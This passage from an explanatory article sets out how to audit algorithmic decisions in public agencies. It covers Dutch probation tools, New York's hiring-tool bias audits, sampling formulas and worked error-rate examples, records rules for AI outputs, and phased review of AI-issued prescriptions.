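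In February 2026 another Dutch body, the Inspectorate of Justice and Security, found that the algorithms the probation service uses to help judge whether someone will reoffend were wrong 20% of the time (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The service uses them in about 44,000 cases a year, so at that rate about 8,800 assessments a year would be wrong. According to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), the tool often set the risk too low, particularly for drug users and people with serious mental health conditions. The 20% covers only the tool's predictions, and judges may have reached a different view from the rest of the file.

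### New York City's hiring-tool audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to obtain an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers private companies and city agencies.

The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum. The law also covers only one kind of bias, and only for race and sex, which is why *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the name "disparate impact audit".

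An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picked the right people. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. Gerchick and colleagues found real audits that used a random-number function to generate the applicants' scores.

They collected 116 audits in 44 reports, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central archive. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. To see how much this could matter, they recalculated each ratio as if everyone with missing data belonged to one group. In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 50 applicants whose sex was not recorded, and that all 50 were women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.2, so the published 0.8 could be far too high or far too low.

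Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%. More than half of the audits already reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, so a firm can publish an audit containing little or none of its own hiring data. Each employer decides whether its tool falls under the law, so if a company has published no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or concluded that the law didn't apply.

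The city hardly enforced these requirements. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's review of two years of enforcement. City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

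The city has a separate annual report on the algorithms its agencies use. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the report relies on the agencies to report their own tools.

### An outcome audit, step by step

The Dutch auditors had access to the algorithms but mostly checked controls, and the New York auditors produced numbers that didn't measure errors. An outcome audit needs access to real decisions and a standard for judging them. State unemployment offices already do much of this every week, though without recording whether AI was involved.

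Suppose an office decides 50,000 benefit claims a year, and its software flags 5,000 of them as doubtful. Officials decide every claim.

1. The auditors name the decision and the standard of correctness. Here the decision is whether to grant or refuse the claim. It is correct if it matches the rules in force that day and the facts the office had or should have obtained. The auditors fix this before they see any results, so that nobody can choose a flattering standard afterwards.
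2. They choose a comparison, either decisions from before the office had the software or current decisions made without it.
3. They draw claims at random from the flagged group and the unflagged group separately, 1,000 from each. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 200 flagged claims.
4. Reviewers who work for someone else decide each claim again. They don't see the flag, the software's reasons or the official's decision, any of which could pull them towards the same answer.
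5. The auditors count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, for each group of claimants. Two groups can have the same error rate while one mostly loses money it is owed and the other mostly receives too much.
6. They follow the wrongly refused claimants. If the reviewers find 90 wrong refusals, and 18 of those people appealed and 15 won, the appeal system corrected 15 mistakes and left 75.
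7. They publish the results with a margin of error, along with the standard and the method.

Suppose the reviewers find 120 wrong decisions among the 1,000 flagged claims and 30 among the 1,000 unflagged ones. Adding these together gives 7.5%, which is misleading because flagged claims are half of the sample but only a tenth of the office's work. The right calculation weights each rate by its share of the claims:

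12% × 0.1 + 3% × 0.9 = 3.9%

The 95% margin of error is about one percentage point, so the office made roughly 1,460 to 2,440 wrong decisions that year. The best estimate is 1,950, of which 600 were on flagged claims and 1,350 on unflagged ones. Auditors who looked only at the flagged claims, where the error rate is four times as high, would have missed more than two thirds of the wrong decisions.

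Sampling can easily miss rare harms. If the software loses one claim in 5,000, ten people a year are affected, and a random sample of 1,825 claims has about a 69% chance of containing none of them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes finding such cases by collecting reports from people who have had a problem with a system and looking for patterns across them. Auditors can use these reports to decide where to take an extra sample, but not to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many people had the same problem and didn't report it.

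### How many cases to check

For a simple random sample, the number of cases depends on the expected error rate (p) and the margin of error the auditors will accept (d):

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, auditors need 3.84 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases. To estimate it to within two points, they need 457. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

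Comparing two groups takes more. To tell an error rate of 5% from one of 7%, the usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 2,207 cases in each group. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and the 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. To tell 5% from 6%, auditors would need about 8,146 cases in each group. An agency that checks 200 files before launch and 200 afterwards would probably miss differences this small, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

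### Staged rollout or past cases

An agency that hasn't launched its tool can introduce it in stages, with a lottery to decide which offices go first. If 40 of its 80 offices start in January and the rest in July, the later offices show what would have happened without the tool until July.

Assigning whole offices by lottery takes more files than assigning individual claims, because claims in the same office are shaped by the same managers and habits and so resemble each other. Even if the resemblance is slight (an intraclass correlation of 0.01), telling a 5% rate from a 7% rate takes about 122 claims from each of the 80 offices, or 4,880 in each group instead of 2,207. With only ten offices in each group, no number of claims would be enough for a simple comparison, though comparing each office with its own earlier record would help.

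Most tools are already in use, so auditors will usually have to rely on past cases. *Applied and Filtered*, for example, uses five years of real decisions to look for disparities at each stage of recruitment, so its method can distinguish gaps that arise when people apply from gaps that arise when the agency filters them.

Comparing years can mislead because the law, the staff and the claimants also change. Auditors can partly correct for this by giving the same reviewers old and new files in shuffled order, with the rules that applied to each. But if the old files are missing, or the office kept only the ones that went to appeal, there is no fair baseline. An agency that plans to buy a tool should therefore first set aside a random sample of its current decisions, which costs almost nothing.

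### When the right answer is disputed

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when wrong decisions are rare, a few reviewer mistakes badly distort the measured error rate. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong and reviewers misjudge 2% of files. They catch nearly all of the wrong decisions but also mark 2% of the right ones as wrong, so the measured error rate is 6.8%.

Where the rules leave room for disagreement, the best approach is to have two people review each file and to publish the error rate as a range. If both reviewers reject 70 of 1,825 decisions and only one of them rejects another 60, the error rate is between 3.8% and 7.1%. A third reviewer can settle the 60 disputed decisions, but the range should stay in the report because it shows how much of the error rate depends on disagreement about the rules.

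A harder problem arises when the software predicts a poor proxy for what the agency cares about. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a child-alert system in a Latin American country. The system was supposed to identify children whose rights were at risk, but the model predicted which children would enter a protection programme that separated them from their families. The auditors found that the developers had chosen this target because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, sometimes because it has no room, so a model could predict entry perfectly and still overlook them. Auditors should therefore judge correctness by the law or the purpose of the programme the software serves, never by the variable the software predicts.

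### Small groups and private data

In a random sample of 1,825 claims, a group that makes up 5% of claimants has about 91. If the group's error rate is 5%, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points either way, so auditors could hardly distinguish a very good service from a bad one. The New York law lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often left out Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants for this reason.

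Auditors can reduce the margin of error by sampling extra cases from the small group and weighting them down in the total. With 457 cases, the margin falls to two points. If the group has only 60 claims a year, auditors can check all of them. Finding no errors among the 60 is reassuring about that year, but an underlying error rate of 5% would produce the same result about one time in 20, so auditors should combine several years before drawing a conclusion.

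The reviewers need people's full files, and the comparison requires data, such as ethnicity, that many offices don't collect. Reviewers can work inside the agency under the same duty of confidentiality as its officials, and publish only totals. The auditors can run a voluntary survey of the sampled claimants' backgrounds and store the answers apart from the claims. Where people decline, the auditors can publish upper and lower bounds, as Gerchick and colleagues did for missing data.

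Confidentiality agreements should protect claimants but still allow the findings to be published. The team that audited the child-alert system worked under such an agreement and delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never published it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a case with a better outcome, a simple rule-based risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to check grants. After scrutiny exposed a problem with the profile, the minister apologised on the government's behalf in 2024. A commissioning agency can reduce the temptation to withhold an audit by announcing a publication date before the work starts.

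### Cost, suppliers and targets

If a reviewer needs an hour for each file and two people read each one, an audit of 1,825 files takes 3,650 hours, or a little over two full-time jobs for a year. The sample size hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, so the cost matters more to small offices. It would be very small for Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which made 1.4 million advance payments in a year, but an office with 10,000 claims might spend everything the software saved on the audit. That office could accept a margin of error of two percentage points, which takes 914 hours, or share one audit with other offices that use the same product for the same kind of claim.

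Suppliers may refuse to give access to their software. The Dutch identity data office's contract had no clear terms about the algorithm, so the office couldn't check whether the passport-photo tool still worked or whether it rejected some nationalities more often. Public bodies can be just as unwilling. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the materials for an experiment on a welfare-fraud model. They sent requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over its model.

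An outcome audit avoids much of this difficulty because reviewers can judge decisions without the source code. In the passport example, auditors could have looked at a sample of rejected photographs. They also need to know what the software recommended in each case, so the contract should require the supplier to save each output with the version of the software that produced it. The buyer should ask for this before signing, when it has the most leverage. To help auditors find out why errors happen, the supplier can let them run their own tests through an online connection without showing them the model's inner workings.

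A published error rate can also become a target. Managers who have to stay below 5% could send the hard claims elsewhere, relax the definition of an error or press reviewers to give officials the benefit of the doubt. Gerchick and colleagues cite a related worry that auditors will choose whichever data or model makes a tool look fair.

An outside body can prevent some of this by drawing the sample after the office has made its decisions, so that staff can't take extra care with the files that will be audited. It can report wrong refusals alongside wrong approvals, because an office can easily reduce one by increasing the other. It can also re-review some of the files itself. None of this fully works if a manager's job depends on one number, so it is safer to use the first few audits to find out which kinds of claim go wrong, with no penalty attached to the total.

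### Which AI outputs agencies may discard

Auditors can check an AI system's output only if someone kept it. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained which AI materials count as federal records. Material may become a record if an agency relies on it in making a decision, circulates it or builds it into an agency system, but using an AI tool doesn't create a record in itself.

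| Likely to be a record | Likely not to be a record |
|---|---|
| An output that the agency saves in its system and uses for official business | A query result that nobody used |
| A prompt that an employee circulates or uses officially | Prompts saved only to jog an employee's memory |
| An activity log that the agency uses in an investigation | An activity log kept only for personal convenience |
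| A meeting summary that serves as the official record | Rough notes that nobody else saw |

A recommendation that an official relied on in refusing a claim should therefore count as a record. But an agency doesn't have to keep every record for long. According to the National Archives, some AI records may be "intermediary", meaning the agency may destroy them once it has created the next record. An AI-drafted refusal might be intermediary as soon as the official signs the final letter. The agency could then keep the decision but lawfully discard the draft, which would show whether the official had changed anything.

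A chatbot's advice on a claim may also leave no trace in the file, because text that stays on a company's platform is not necessarily something the agency has "received". More than 3.4 million people across government were using AI in May, according to Will's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (2026).

The guidance allows agencies to keep more. An agency should treat material as a record if it needs that material for legal or business purposes. The archives give the example of requiring staff to save the prompts they use to search for documents under freedom-of-information law. An agency could also require staff to save any AI output about an individual's claim, at least until the appeal deadline and the next audit have passed.

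### Moving from every case to a sample

An agency that starts by checking every decision will eventually want to check only a sample. Suppose a state lets AI issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

A clean record at the first stage would be limited evidence that the AI chooses well. If the AI made a bad choice for 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance of finding no bad choices among the first 100. By the 500th patient that chance is below 1%, so a clean record at the second stage would be much stronger evidence. For some patients, the physician should choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. The reviews should include people whom the AI declined to treat, since a wrong refusal never produces a prescription to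 check.

The weekly sample is meant instead to detect whether the AI gets worse, perhaps after a software update. Suppose the physician checks 20 cases a week and the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%. An error in a single week is weak evidence of a jump, because even at 1% about one week in five will contain an error. Four weeks of cases give stronger evidence. If the state brought back full review whenever those 80 cases contained three or more errors, it would raise a false alarm in about 5% of four-week periods when the error rate was still 1%, and would catch the jump within four weeks about 77% of the time. The state would need to set this threshold before the sampling starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away errors.
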